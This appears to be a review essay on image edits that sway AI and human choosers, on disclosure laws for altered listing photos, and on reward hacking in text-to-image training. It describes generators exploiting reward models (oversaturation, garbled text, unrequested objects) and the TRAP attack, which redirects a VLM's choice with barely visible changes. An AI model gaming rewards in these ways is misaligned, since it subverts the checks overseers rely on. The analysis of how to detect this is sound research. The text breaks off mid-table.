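All nine models date from early 2026 or before, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on current models, and the differences among the nine give little basis for predicting how current models would respond. With CVPO's images, GPT-5.2 favoured the optimised version less strongly than the older GPT-4o did (0.35 against 0.47). But Gemini 3 Pro (0.43) was affected nearly as much as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash (0.46).

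### Clicks from real shoppers

People in the experiments saw only the pictures and lost nothing by choosing badly. Shoppers also see prices and reviews, and most of them ignore most advertisements. The closest field test is *Evolving Creatives with Clicks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which edited existing advertising images and showed them to shoppers at the Chinese retailer JD.com for a week, with about 20 million views in total. Several models suggested changes, and the same image editor made them all. Suggestions from Google's Gemini raised the click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click, by 5.52% relative to the original images, and those from OpenAI's GPT raised it by 3.25%.

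Zhang and colleagues also trained their own model to suggest edits. It learned first from pairs of advertisements for the same product that had attracted different numbers of clicks, and then from the clicks on its own edits. This was in effect an editing loop with shoppers as the judges. The model's suggestions raised clicks by 6.86%, but, as in the Visual Persuasion experiments, a general-purpose model with no feedback, here Gemini, produced most of that gain. The researchers give no margins of error for these figures, so it is uncertain whether their model is better than Gemini.

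The gains are much smaller than those in the laboratory. At the low click rates usual for advertisements, a 5.5% rise in clicks amounts to about 0.05 units of utility, compared with 0.8 for the zero-shot edits shown to the nine models. The comparison is loose, since clicking on an advertisement differs from choosing between two pictures. The JD.com images also started as finished advertisements, while many of Cherep and colleagues' products started on plain backgrounds. The rise in clicks could still be worth a lot to a large seller.

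The same study gives a reason to doubt VLM judges. When Zhang and colleagues showed general-purpose models two images of the same product and asked which had attracted more clicks, the models were right 48% to 50% of the time, no better than chance. Even a model trained for the task reached only 60%. Gemini could suggest edits that shoppers liked, but it could not tell which of two existing images they preferred. If that holds more widely, a loop with a VLM judge may get most of its real-world benefit from the first edit, with later comparisons selecting for qualities that have little effect on clicks.

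INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes a system that Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura tested on Instagram for an outdoor-activities company. The system generated landscape images and used the clicks they received to choose what to try next. Its final images had an average click-through rate of 0.98%, against 0.65% for a professional designer's images and 0.78% for those of an AI system that aimed only for beauty. Eighteen months later, the system had not been retrained and its lead over the company's current human-made campaign was much smaller, at 3.38% to 3.24%. Because the tests involved one company and a different human campaign each time, it is hard to tell whether the system's advantage had faded or the human-made ads had improved.

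The search also had to produce images that the company would accept. The *Online Appendix* by Daviet and Nishimura (2026) shows little overlap between the images with the highest predicted click rates and those most likely to be acceptable for the brand. Optimising for clicks alone would often have produced images that the company didn't want to use.

Other studies of AI-made advertisements disagree with one another. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* summarises experiments in which advertisements made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than those made by human experts, but using AI to modify human-made advertisements brought no significant improvement. According to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, people found the modified images less realistic. These findings on modified advertisements seem to conflict with JD.com's results,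 perhaps partly because JD.com's staff reviewed every edited image before shoppers saw it.

Looking artificial also seems to have mattered in a larger study of advertisements on the platform Taboola. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,633 advertisements in sets that shared an advertiser, campaign and starting date. On average, AI-generated and human-made images attracted similar numbers of clicks. But AI images that raters thought were definitely human-made had about 33% higher odds of a click than human-made images with the same rating, and this advantage disappeared as the images looked more artificial. Strong, warm colours made people suspect AI. Editing loops favour these colours, so they could easily push an image past the point where editing still helps with people.

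The Taboola data are from summer 2023, and the image generator was Stable Diffusion 2, which is long out of date. Slides from a later talk, *AI in disguise* (Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026), report that images from newer generators still vary in how artificial they look. AI-made advertisements may also need to do more than pass as human-made. In a study of 3,000 American consumers, *AI-Generated Ads Perform Worse Than Human-Made Ones* (Peruta, 2026) found that they were less effective even when people couldn't tell the difference.

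### From clicks to purchases

*Creative4U* (2025) presents a model that selects advertising images. In month-long tests on the Chinese marketplace Taobao, it raised the click-through rate by 1.3% to 2.4% compared with an older selection method. The conversion rate, normally the share of clicks that lead to a purchase, also rose slightly, by 0.35% to 0.96%, so the more attractive pictures did not bring in a larger share of people who left after reading the description. Because the model only chose among existing images, the tests provide little evidence about images that an editor has made more attractive than the product.

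Two competing food delivery platforms in India, Zomato and Swiggy, introduced tools for generating pictures of dishes in late 2023. Zomato banned AI-generated dish pictures in August 2024 after customers complained that they were misleading, while Swiggy continued to allow them. In *Generative AI Content Governance and Market Outcomes*, Dai, Li and Telang (2026) found that after the ban, orders at Zomato's restaurants rose by 10.4% and revenue by 9.3%, relative to Swiggy's. Most of the increase came from customers new to a restaurant.

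The ban's extensive press coverage may have won Zomato customers regardless of the pictures, but the pictures themselves also seem to have mattered. Dai and colleagues found that Zomato's advantage was greatest over Swiggy restaurants whose pictures looked most AI-generated, and largely disappeared against Swiggy restaurants that used the same pictures on both platforms. Each restaurant might still gain from a more attractive picture than its neighbour's, even if a menu full of such pictures makes customers reluctant to try anywhere new. Pairwise tests cannot detect this reluctance because the chooser always has to pick one of the two images.

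## Presentation and substance: when an edit informs, flatters or deceives

Cherep and colleagues' identity constraint keeps an editing loop from swapping the item for a better one, but it does much less to stop a picture from misleading people about the item it shows.

### The identity constraint and its test

The identity test I checks whether an edited image x still shows the same thing as the original x₀, apart from "allowed nuisance variation", meaning differences that the researchers have decided to ignore. The images that pass form the set

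C(x₀) = {x : I(x, x₀) = 1}

A loop maintains identity if every image it produces, in every round, belongs to this set. Cherep and colleagues allow changes to minor amenities.

The researchers checked the results with a matching exercise on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. For each of the four tasks, a participant matched ten original images to the ten final images that CVPO had made from them. Two participants attempted each of the 400 pairs. For 11 pairs (2.75%), ten of them portraits and one a frying pan, both got it wrong. Editing may not have caused every failure, because the dataset contains two very similar steel frying pans and two synthetic people who look the same. In their own review, the researchers marked 13 images as possibly showing a different thing or person.

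For portraits alone, the failure rate was 10%. Many of the original portraits were full-length, and the loops often cropped them to the head and shoulders. The editor then had to invent detail for a face that had been small in the original, which probably explains some of the failures.

The 2.75% also leaves out pairs that only one participant got wrong. Average accuracy was 85.5%, so about 116 of the 800 matches were wrong, and for roughly 94 pairs one participant was right and the other wrong. Carelessness explains part of the error. One participant got only 17.5% right, and predicted accuracy rose from 78% for the fastest participant to 93% for the slowest. A wrong match can also cause a second one by using up an image that belongs in another match.

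The exercise was easy in another respect, because participants only had to see that an edited bedroom looked more like its own original than like nine other hotel pictures. The products were so varied that matching a chair with a chair was often enough. The results are good evidence that the loops did not win by replacing items entirely, but they don't show that the items stayed the same in ways a buyer would care about.

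An edit can add a pool to a house and still leave the house easy to recognise. The summaries of recurring edits include several changes to features that a buyer would consider part of the property. CVPO updated siding, garage doors and porticos, although its instructions required the editor to keep the house structure "exactly unchanged". VisualFeedbackDescent gave hotels fireplaces, floor-to-ceiling windows and city views, and it changed the material of some products. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between presentation and substance can be fuzzy.

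### Three kinds of edit

An informative edit makes a true feature easier to see, as when brightening a dark photo can show how large a room is. A flattering edit, such as adding golden evening light, adds appeal but no information about the item. A deceptive edit leads the chooser to believe something false about the item, such as that a house has a pool when it doesn't.

A single image can inform, flatter and deceive. When the loop moved the wooden chair to a terrace above the Amalfi Coast, the darker background may have made its pale cushions easier to see, which would inform the viewer. The sea view flattered the chair. The terrace also suggested that the chair can stay outdoors, which is deceptive if it can't.

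Two tests help to tell these edits apart. An edit passes the delivery test if the seller can and will provide what the picture leads the chooser to expect, at the stated price. An edit that adds a fire pit fails this test if the seller could build one but has no plans to. An edit passes the disclosure test if the chooser would still pick the item after learning what the edit changed.

Deceptive edits fail the delivery test. Informative edits should pass both the delivery and disclosure tests, since someone who learns that a photo was brightened to show the room properly has no reason to change their mind. Flattering edits pass the delivery test but can fail the disclosure test. For example, if a traveller loses interest in a hotel on seeing the plain photo, their interest had depended on the lighting.

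The disclosure test has to focus on the people who chose the image because of the edit. In an earlier example, editing a hotel photo raised its win rate against two rivals from 50% to 59%. If the edit put nobody off, 50 of every 59 people who chose the edited photo would have chosen the original anyway. Even if the other nine all changed their minds on learning of the edit, 85% would stand by their choice, so a survey of everyone who chose the hotel would look reassuring.

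A better experiment would show one group the original photo, a second the edited photo, and a third both photos with a list of the changes. If the third group chose much as the first did, the edit's effect would depend on choosers not knowing about it. Cherep and colleagues' human studies did not make this comparison.

### Hard cases from the experiment

Dusk lighting usually passes the delivery test, because every house can be seen at dusk. But the edited pictures often include lit windows and garden lamps, and the lamps may not exist. A sunset behind the house also suggests which way it faces, which the editor may have no way of knowing.

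Removing a parked car from the picture can be informative, because the buyer sees more of the front of the house and the car will be gone by the time they move in. Removing power lines is deceptive, because the lines will still be there. Neither edit changes the house, so both satisfy the identity constraint.

An added fire pit or outdoor kitchen fails the delivery test unless the seller builds it, but a caption can change what viewers expect. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2025* (2026), an analysis of a bill on rental listings, describes digital staging as a valuable way to show a property's potential, but says it can deceive renters unless the listing discloses it and shows the property as it is. The picture of the fire pit becomes informative if it is captioned "possible garden design" and placed beside a photo of the bare lawn.

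A job candidate edited into a suit can wear one to the interview, and recruiters know that people dress up for photographs, so the edit passes the delivery test. It might fail the disclosure test if a recruiter took the suit as a sign that the candidate understood what the job required, when the software had chosen it. VisualFeedbackDescent also replaced traditional and military clothing with suits, which removed true information about the candidates.

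Restyled hair is similar in that a candidate can usually get a haircut, but the same loop also changed the texture of some candidates' hair, and texture varies with ancestry. If a judge prefers the altered version, the edit may work by accommodating a prejudice. It could still pass both tests, because they cover only whether the chooser was misled, and the harm falls on candidates who keep their own hair. The summaries don't show whether hair affected any choices.

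The loops also opened some products to show cash, identity cards and credit cards inside. A shopper who sees a bag full of cash does not expect the money to come with it, so the delivery test has to depend on what the chooser believes, not on everything in the picture. Opening the bag may also inform the shopper by showing the pockets. But a VLM might treat the money as part of the offer, in which case the picture would deceive the model without deceiving any person.

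### The argument that swayed choosers are manipulated

Cherep and colleagues warn that people who control the images in a marketplace could use these loops to manipulate VLMs, and potentially human users, into favouring some items "without changing their substantive qualities". They don't set out the argument in full, but it could run as follows:

1. The edit changes which item the chooser picks.
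2. It neither improves the item nor gives the chooser accurate information about it.
3. The chooser therefore has no better reason to pick the item than before.
4. The seller used the edit because it changes choices, whether or not it informs anyone.
5. Deliberately changing someone's choice without giving them a better reason is manipulation.
6. A chooser swayed by such an edit has therefore been manipulated.

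The experiments support the first premise well. The second premise limits the argument to flattering and deceptive edits. The fourth applies especially well to a seller who uses an editing loop, because the loop keeps whatever wins. The seller might never learn which changes made the difference, and might not intend to deceive anyone.

The fifth premise is the weakest, because it would imply that a shop manipulates its customers by playing pleasant music. Philosophers disagree about what else manipulation requires, and some hold that the influence has to be hidden. A narrower premise would count an influence as manipulation only if it depends on the chooser not knowing about it. An edit that fails the disclosure test would meet that condition.

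It is also unclear whether anyone can wrong a VLM by manipulating it. But a bad booking harms the traveller who relied on the model, so the argument can be about the traveller instead. A seller who exploits a quirk of the traveller's booking agent gets the traveller's money without giving them a reason to spend it.

Buyers can allow for edits only if they expect them. Estate agents have staged rooms for decades and buyers allow for it, so advertisers have a good case that warm light is ordinary styling. But physical staging requires real furniture and can't remove a power line, while an image editor can add a pool as easily as a plant. The Assembly committee quotes DeAnn Wiley, an artist who compared a Detroit rental listing with a street-level photo of the same house. Wiley noticed that landlords' AI staging also cleaned up the walls, paint and windows. A renter who expects virtual furniture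 might not think to check the paint. A VLM would also have to allow for edits, and the models' strong preference for edited images suggests that they do so too little or not at all.

Cherep and colleagues themselves raise another objection. Some of the added amenities would make a hotel or house more useful, so a rational chooser should prefer it. That challenges the third premise, but only if the amenities exist. If they don't, the chooser has reasoned well from a false belief, as victims of deception often do. The objection does more damage to the experiment as a measure of how much irrelevant cues sway models, because the choices combine a rational response to better amenities with a response to styling. The researchers say the rational part is hard to quantify. The experiment would come closer to measuring styling alone if the editor could change only light and colour, as in Moon and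 colleagues' photo-retouching system.

People also respond to these edits, often strongly, so the booking agent may have picked what its user would have picked from the same pictures. It has still not served the user well if they would reject the hotel after seeing the original photo. Cherep and colleagues suggest that users who state their preferences clearly enough might override the model's own. That would help people who are good at instructing AI agents and leave others exposed.

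The argument holds for edits that add a nonexistent pool or remove real power lines, although "deception" describes those cases more exactly. For edits that add warm light or a business suit, whether it holds depends on whether the effect would persist if the edit were disclosed, which the experiments did not test.

### What the law requires

Laws against misleading advertising already cover many deceptive edits, whatever tool the seller used. In Wisconsin, licensed estate agents may not advertise in a way that is "false, deceptive, or misleading" (Counsel Stack, *Wis. Stat. § 452.136*, 2026). The American realtors' code of ethics, which the Wisconsin Realtors Association quotes, similarly requires "a true picture" in advertising.

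Newer laws add a duty to disclose. Under the California Legislature's *AB 723* (2025), an estate agent who advertises a property for sale with a digitally altered image must disclose the alteration in a reasonably conspicuous statement on or next to the image, with a link or QR code to the original. On websites the agent controls, the listing itself must include the original or a link to it. The governor approved the law on October 10, 2025, and agents have had to comply since January 1, 2026. A wilful violation is a crime, with a fine of up to $10,000, up to six months in jail, or both.

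The law applies when someone uses editing software or AI to add, remove or change elements of the image. Its examples include furniture, paint colour, landscaping, utility poles and views through windows. It exempts common adjustments, such as lighting, colour correction and cropping, if they do not change how the image represents the property. The table compares a plain reading of these rules with the delivery test.

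| Edit to a photo of a house for sale | Will the buyer get what they expect? | Does AB 723 require disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| Brighter exposure | Yes | No |
| New sunset sky | Usually | Probably |
| Parked car removed | Yes | Probably |
| Virtual sofa added | Usually, if buyers know that furniture is not included | Yes |
| Power lines removed | No | Yes |
| Fire pit added | No | Yes |

California therefore requires disclosure of many harmless edits as well as deceptive ones. This makes the law easier to apply, because nobody has to prove that a buyer was misled. But if most listings carry the same label, buyers can't use it to tell which edits matter and will have to look at the original photo instead.

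The California Department of Real Estate's *Artificial Intelligence in California Real Estate* (2026) warns agents that failing to review AI-generated images may lead to a violation, even if an alteration was unintentional. An agent who runs an editing loop and publishes the winning image would be responsible for anything the editor added.

A second California law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 2025* (2026), extends the duty to rental advertisements. It applies to anyone who advertises a rental, not only licensed agents, and covers images that AI generated from scratch. Both laws leave the rules on false advertising in force, so a label does not automatically make a deceptive picture legal.

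The rental law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and landlords' representatives object to the cost. In Bisnow's *The New Challenge For Apartment Managers* (2026), one industry representative estimates that thousands of apartment communities in California would need new photographs. Jonas Bordo, who runs the rental site Dwellsy, says that hardly anyone keeps the original photographs. About 8% of leases go to people who have not visited the home. For most other renters, the main harm from a misleading picture is a wasted visit.

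Wisconsin chose a narrower rule, which takes effect on the same day. Under the Wisconsin Legislature's *2025 Assembly Bill 456* (2025), licensed agents have to disclose an alteration only if it "creates a false or misleading impression of the property". This rule is closer to the delivery test and avoids labels on harmless edits. But the agent, who benefits from the edit, is the first to judge whether it misleads, and the rule does not require access to the original photo.

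A proposed disclosure rule in New South Wales, Australia, also depends on whether the image misleads. The NSW Government's *Minns Government introduces new laws to protect the personal data of renters* describes mandatory disclosure when someone alters a rental image to conceal faults and mislead applicants. Information Age reports the government's example of a double bed digitally added to a room that only has space for a single. Even renters who don't expect the bed to be included will expect a double bed to fit. The proposed penalties were 5,500 Australian dollars for individuals and 22,000 for businesses. By April 2026 the bill had passed the lower house of the state parliament.

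The European Union's rules extend beyond property. Article 50 of its AI Act, which took effect on August 2, 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026), requires disclosure of deep fakes. PPC Land explains that the term includes AI-generated or manipulated images that resemble existing objects or places and would falsely appear authentic or truthful, so an edited photo of a real hotel room could qualify. The European Commission (2026) published guidelines on July 20, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard highlights their example of an advertisement with an AI-generated product image that could mislead people about the real product. Another firm, Greenberg Traurig, noted that under the draft guidelines the duty applied even if nobody meant to deceive.

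### Platform rules and compliance

Platforms can act faster than legislatures, but Bordo told Bisnow that most have no rules on AI-generated images. One exception is Metro MLS, a property-listing service that estate agents in Wisconsin use, which began enforcing its rules on September 1, 2026. The Close's *How Far Can Agents Edit a Listing Photo?* (2026) explains that agents must upload the original immediately before the altered version, watermark the altered version and describe the changes in the listing's public remarks. An agent who uses an altered image as the primary photo can face a penalty of $10 a day until they replace it.

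The rule on primary photos covers the right picture if buyers see that one when they compare search results, as they do on most property sites. An agent can still use virtual staging further down the listing, where buyers can check it against the original. But the penalty is small compared with the price of a house, and an agent who expected a better photo to speed up a sale might pay it. Zomato's ban on AI-generated dish pictures was stricter, but it also ruled out pictures that showed the food accurately.

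Many sellers appear not to disclose their edits. Delozier (2026), in *Most AI-altered listings go undisclosed, California law bans it*, reports that the company Coraly found digital alterations in 10.8% of listing photos on major property websites. More than 90% of the altered photos had no visible disclosure. These figures don't measure violations of California's law, since most states have no such rule and some of the alterations may have been exempt.

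The American laws also depend on a person reading the label. An AI agent that receives only the photo will miss a statement printed beside it. But California's requirement to link to the original could help agents too. If an agent followed the links and compared the unedited photos, most of the edits would no longer affect its choice.

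## When the score rises and the image does not improve

A traveller and an AI booking agent may both prefer the hotel photo with warmer light, even though they can learn little about the room from the light. Other edits raise a model's score without making the photo more appealing to people. For example, a VLM might give its highest score to a version so saturated that the bedspread seems to glow, while most travellers would prefer the original.

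Over-optimisation means pushing a score so far that it keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. Reward hacking means that a model has learned to exploit a weakness in the score. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count it as reward hacking when an image generator's scores rise but people judge its images to be worse.

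Showing the images to people distinguishes over-optimisation from persuasion. By that test, most of Cherep and colleagues' edits were persuasive, because they swayed people as well as the VLMs. CVPO's advantage over VisualTextGrad, another of their optimisation loops, was closer to over-optimisation, because people didn't share the VLMs' strong preference for CVPO's images.

### How error wins a comparison

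Suppose that an image's score is the sum of its quality and an error:

S = Q + E

Suppose a judge's score for an image is the sum of its quality, Q, which is how much people would like it, and an error, E, which is whatever the judge adds or subtracts for reasons that people don't share. Q and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone generates 100 images and keeps the one with the highest score.

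The variances of quality and error add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so each accounts on average for half of the winning score. The chosen image is therefore, on average, only about 1.8 better than a typical one, while a judge that made no errors would have chosen one about 2.5 better.

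When the variances differ, the share of the winning score that reflects quality is

Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E))

If the error has four times the variance of quality, the winning score averages 5.6, but only a fifth of that, about 1.1, is quality. Selecting with a less reliable judge raises the score more but improves the image less.

In this model, searching further still improves the chosen image. The best of 10,000 images has an average score of 5.4 and an average quality of 2.7. Quality stalls only if the error can reach extreme values that quality can't match. Suppose instead that the judge is exactly right about most images, but one image in 100 contains a pattern that adds 20 to its score, regardless of quality. With ten images to choose from, the pattern is usually absent, and the winner is on average 1.4 better than a typical image. This gain rises to 1.5 with 30 images, then falls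 to 1.1 with 100 and 0.9 with 300, because sets of 100 or more usually include an image with the pattern, which beats every image without it.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if only outputs above a minimum score are accepted, and that minimum keeps rising, their average quality can eventually fall back to that of a random output. This happens when the score's error is independent of quality and heavy-tailed (extreme errors are rare but much more common than a normal distribution would allow), and extreme quality is much rarer than extreme error. If the error instead has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising with the minimum score. The two reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, but both score text, and image reward models may differ.

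Scoring errors that are independent of quality can make a search useless, but on average they can't make the chosen image worse than a random one, because higher quality always helps an image to win. Quality can fall below its starting point only if whatever raises the score also damages the image. Colour saturation could work this way. Suppose that adding an amount x of saturation changes quality by 2x − x², but raises the judge's score by 2x. People like the picture best at x = 1. At x = 2 they like it no more than the original, and beyond that they like it less, while the score keeps rising at the same rate. If few ordinary photos go past x = 1, the judge's scores will seem to match people's preferences until someone optimises images against them.

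### From one image to a whole generator

An editing loop searches for one good picture, which a seller can check before publishing, whereas training on a reward changes the generator itself. In the usual method, a form of reinforcement learning, the generator makes several images for each prompt and a reward model scores them. The training algorithm then adjusts the generator to make images like the high scorers more likely. The next batch comes from the adjusted generator, so a feature that appeared in one image in a thousand can become common and grow stronger in later batches. The training affects the images the finished generator makes for every new prompt, and nobody can check them all.

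*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compares this kind of training with picking the best of several samples. Its experiments used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters, so the true score was always known. Both methods over-optimised the imperfect score, which had a similar relationship to the true score in each case. This suggests that training is more dangerous mainly because it can optimise the imperfect score much further.

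Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In those experiments, the penalty did not measurably improve the true score that a model reached for a given amount of movement. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed, because a model that very rarely produces an output with an enormous score can greatly raise its average score while hardly changing its overall behaviour. Picking the best of n samples is less vulnerable to this. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards the winning score can grow only about as fast as a power of the logarithm of n.

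Single images can exploit a judge too, and some research shows that changes people barely notice can redirect a VLM's choice. *TRAP* (Kang, Yeon and Singh, 2025) reports a 100% success rate against three open models. An attack counted as a success if the model chose the altered image over three others in more than 25% of trials, the rate expected by chance, so the 100% figure doesn't mean that the models always chose the altered image. The attack still had a real effect, because the researchers started from deliberately poor images, only 14% to 21% of which passed the same test before they were altered. The success rate also stayed high when the researchers raised the threshold.

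### Generators trained on different rewards

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro on several rewards and tracked eight scores as it learned. One reward, HPS, predicts which images people will prefer. Another uses an object detector, Grounding DINO, to check whether the things named in the prompt are in the picture. A third, ORM, is a VLM that other researchers had trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

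Training on each reward raised that reward's score and similar ones but lowered others. Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but made the images match their prompts less well, while training on the detector or on ORM had the opposite effect. HPS produced glaring, oversaturated colours, and the other two rewards produced plain scenes built around a single object. Under every reward, the images also contained malformations such as warped tennis rackets and duplicated limbs. Combining HPS with the detector reduced these problems but didn't remove them.

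Ba and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained a generator only on CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. After 400 steps, the CLIP score rose by 7.3%, but two scores for human preference fell by 2.8% and 4.4%.

When two scores disagree, either could be wrong. Hong and colleagues therefore tested the reward models on 202 pairs of images, each pair made from one prompt. Human judges had found artefacts, such as distorted or merged objects, in one image of each pair and none in the other. HPS gave the artefact-free image the higher score in 108 pairs, or 53%, little better than chance. A widely used aesthetic score did so in 42% of pairs, and more often rated the flawed image higher. The detector and ORM gave both images the same score in over 70% of pairs.

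HPS does better on ordinary comparisons, predicting people's choices 73% of the time in Ba and colleagues' tests on two collections of human preferences. If few images in such collections have serious artefacts, a reward model can predict choices well without penalising artefacts. Training against that model can then make artefacts common, and the accuracy measured beforehand no longer applies.

Hong and colleagues' remedy is an additional reward, ArtifactReward, which is the probability that a VLM answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. An automatic procedure used only about 200 examples to rewrite the question repeatedly until the answers separated clean images from flawed ones. ArtifactReward gave the clean image the higher score in 80% of the 202 pairs.

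Adding it to training made the images more realistic but often lowered their aesthetic rating somewhat. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings of images from the larger version of Janus-Pro, on a benchmark of prompts that require knowledge of the world.

| Reward used in training | Match with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
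| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| Object detector | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Object detector and ArtifactReward | 0.447 | 0.630 | 0.547 |

Training on HPS alone made the images more attractive but less realistic and slightly less faithful to their prompts. With the smaller version of Janus-Pro, the same training improved all three ratings, and realism rose from 0.36 to 0.45. The smaller generator started from a much lower level, where training on even a flawed reward probably helps. The ratings come from GPT-4o, another AI model, so they show that its assessments of these images differ from those of HPS, but they are weaker evidence of what people would prefer.

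### The collapse near step 160

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) saw a more sudden failure when they trained the generator FLUX.1-dev on a version of HPS. The score kept rising, but around step 160 the images became severely over-saturated. With a different reward model, UnifiedReward, the images became unnaturally dark instead. Since the same generator failed in nearly opposite ways, the problem must lie largely in the rewards or in how training used them.

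Wang and colleagues blame a step in the training algorithm, which is called GRPO. It takes a group of images made from one prompt and converts each image's score, r, into an "advantage":

A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

An image's advantage determines how strongly the algorithm pushes the generator towards making similar images. If four images score 0.280, 0.281, 0.282 and 0.283, the highest-scoring one has an advantage of 1.34. Its advantage would be the same if the scores were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The algorithm therefore pushes as hard on a trivial difference as on a large one, and a slight bias in favour of strong colours can dominate training when the images are otherwise about equally good. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) gives the same explanation, with examples in which CLIP and HPS assign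 very similar scores to different images made from one prompt.

Wang and colleagues replaced the scores with win rates. A reward model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. FLUX.1-dev then trained without the collapse. On a test of how well images follow their prompts, it scored 69.5, compared with 61.3 before training, 58.8 after training on HPS and 63.6 after training on UnifiedReward. With eight images per prompt, the comparisons increased the time spent on rewards from three to seven seconds per step.

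Their explanation seems incomplete, because the win rates go through the same formula. If the comparisons put four images in a consistent order, the best one has an advantage of 1.34 however small its lead. Win rates do limit the reward for an extreme score. In a group of eight, an image that scores far above seven similar rivals can have an advantage of about 2.6, but with win rates a consistent winner gets 1.5. This could matter a great deal if the most extreme scores are the most likely to contain large errors.

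In a control experiment, Wang and colleagues turned UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates, keeping the reward model the same. The images darkened much less, but the test score rose only from 63.6 to 64.3. Switching to a reward model that evaluates two images together raised it to 69.5. Win rates therefore seem to have made the training more stable, while most of the gain in following prompts came from the new reward model.

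*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes other methods of addressing the problem. Some reduce the randomness in how the generator produces its training images, and others train reward models on ratings of single items instead of comparisons between pairs. *PAST* (2026) adds rewards for intermediate stages of making an image, but still describes the problem as unresolved.

### What five million votes could not fix

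A reward model might make fewer mistakes if it learned from many more human choices. Ban, Hsu and colleagues were unusually well placed to test this because they work at Arena Intelligence, the company that runs the Arena leaderboard. Visitors to the leaderboard vote between images without knowing which models made them. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), the team trained a reward model on about five million of these votes, which covered more than 100 image generators.

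They then used it to train FLUX.2-dev, a generator that others may download and modify. Each training step used 24 images for each of 48 prompts, so a run of 150 steps used about 173,000 images. They measured progress by having Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the trained generator's images with the original's on 1,000 prompts, with each pair presented in both orders. A win rate of 50% would mean no overall improvement.

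With the new reward model alone, the best win rate was 50.7% (about ±2.7 points). With PickScore, a publicly available preference model, it was 46.1%. These figures are slightly high because the researchers saved five versions during each run and used the same 1,000 prompts to choose the best one and report its win rate. The rewards kept rising, but image quality soon levelled off and then fell. With GPT-5.4 as a second judge, the win rates were 41.7% for the new reward model and 51.7% for PickScore. The two judges ranked the reward models differently, but neither reward model helped much according to either judge. When the researchers trained another generator, Ideogram 4, in the same way, Gemini preferred its images to the original's 27% to 33% of the time.

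When FLUX.2-dev trained on the new reward model, its images stayed attractive but left out more and more of what the prompts described. Ban and colleagues attribute this to combining everything into a single score, which lets a gain in beauty make up for a missing object. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a generator trained on HPSv3, a later version of HPS. The prompt described a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. After 500 steps, the generator added a person who was not in the prompt, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score.

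Five million votes may also contain few examples of the relevant mistakes, because visitors voted on images from existing generators, and nobody had yet trained one of them to exploit this reward model. More votes of the same kind would make the reward model better at judging ordinary images but might not prepare it for the strange ones that training produces.

### Checklists and a veto

Ban and colleagues got much better results by adding rewards that check for specific failures. For each of their 10,000 training prompts, a language model wrote a list of yes-or-no questions, about 18 on average. For a prompt about a mandala made of moons and tiny skulls, the questions include whether there are skulls and whether they are tiny. A VLM answers the questions for each image, and the reward is the share of "yes" answers. If there are no skulls, the question about their size automatically counts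 as a "no".

A generator trained only on this checklist won 37% of comparisons with the original, because its images lost detail and style. Combining the checklist with the preference reward raised the win rate to 58.9%, but the generator began to add objects that made the requested ones easier to recognise. One prompt asked for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the generator put a solid wooden horse on the table as well.

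The researchers therefore wrote a second checklist that penalises unrequested additions. When they applied it to every prompt, it also removed harmless background detail. A prompt for a country road in an Impressionist style, for example, leaves room for flowers. So they had a language model sort the prompts by how strictly the user seemed to mean them, and applied the second checklist only to the strict ones, such as a prompt for a logo with no background. That raised the win rate to 64.2%.

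They then examined 205 cases in which this generator had failed, and found two recurring exploits. The generator added unrequested garbled text, such as meaningless letters on a napkin. It also drifted towards photorealism when the prompt specified another style, such as a storybook illustration. The researchers built a detector for each exploit. The first uses a VLM to check whether a single image contains garbled text. The second is used only when the prompt specifies a style that isn't photographic. The VLM compares the new image with one that the original generator made from the same prompt, and judges which looks more like a photograph.

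The detectors act as a veto on the preference reward:

z′ = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here z is the image's preference score, measured in standard deviations above or below the batch average, and v is 1 if a detector finds an exploit and 0 if not. An image with a score of 1.2 keeps that score if it is clean but gets 0 if it contains garbled text. An image with a score of −0.5 keeps that score either way. The algorithm adds the adjusted score, z′, to the scores from the checklists.

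Under this rule, a clean image gets no bonus for passing the detectors. A bonus would be another reward for the generator to maximise, perhaps by making dull pictures with no text. Ban and colleagues tried both this rule and a bonus. The table shows win rates against the original FLUX.2-dev, as judged by Gemini.

| Rewards used in training | With the reward model built on Arena votes | With PickScore |
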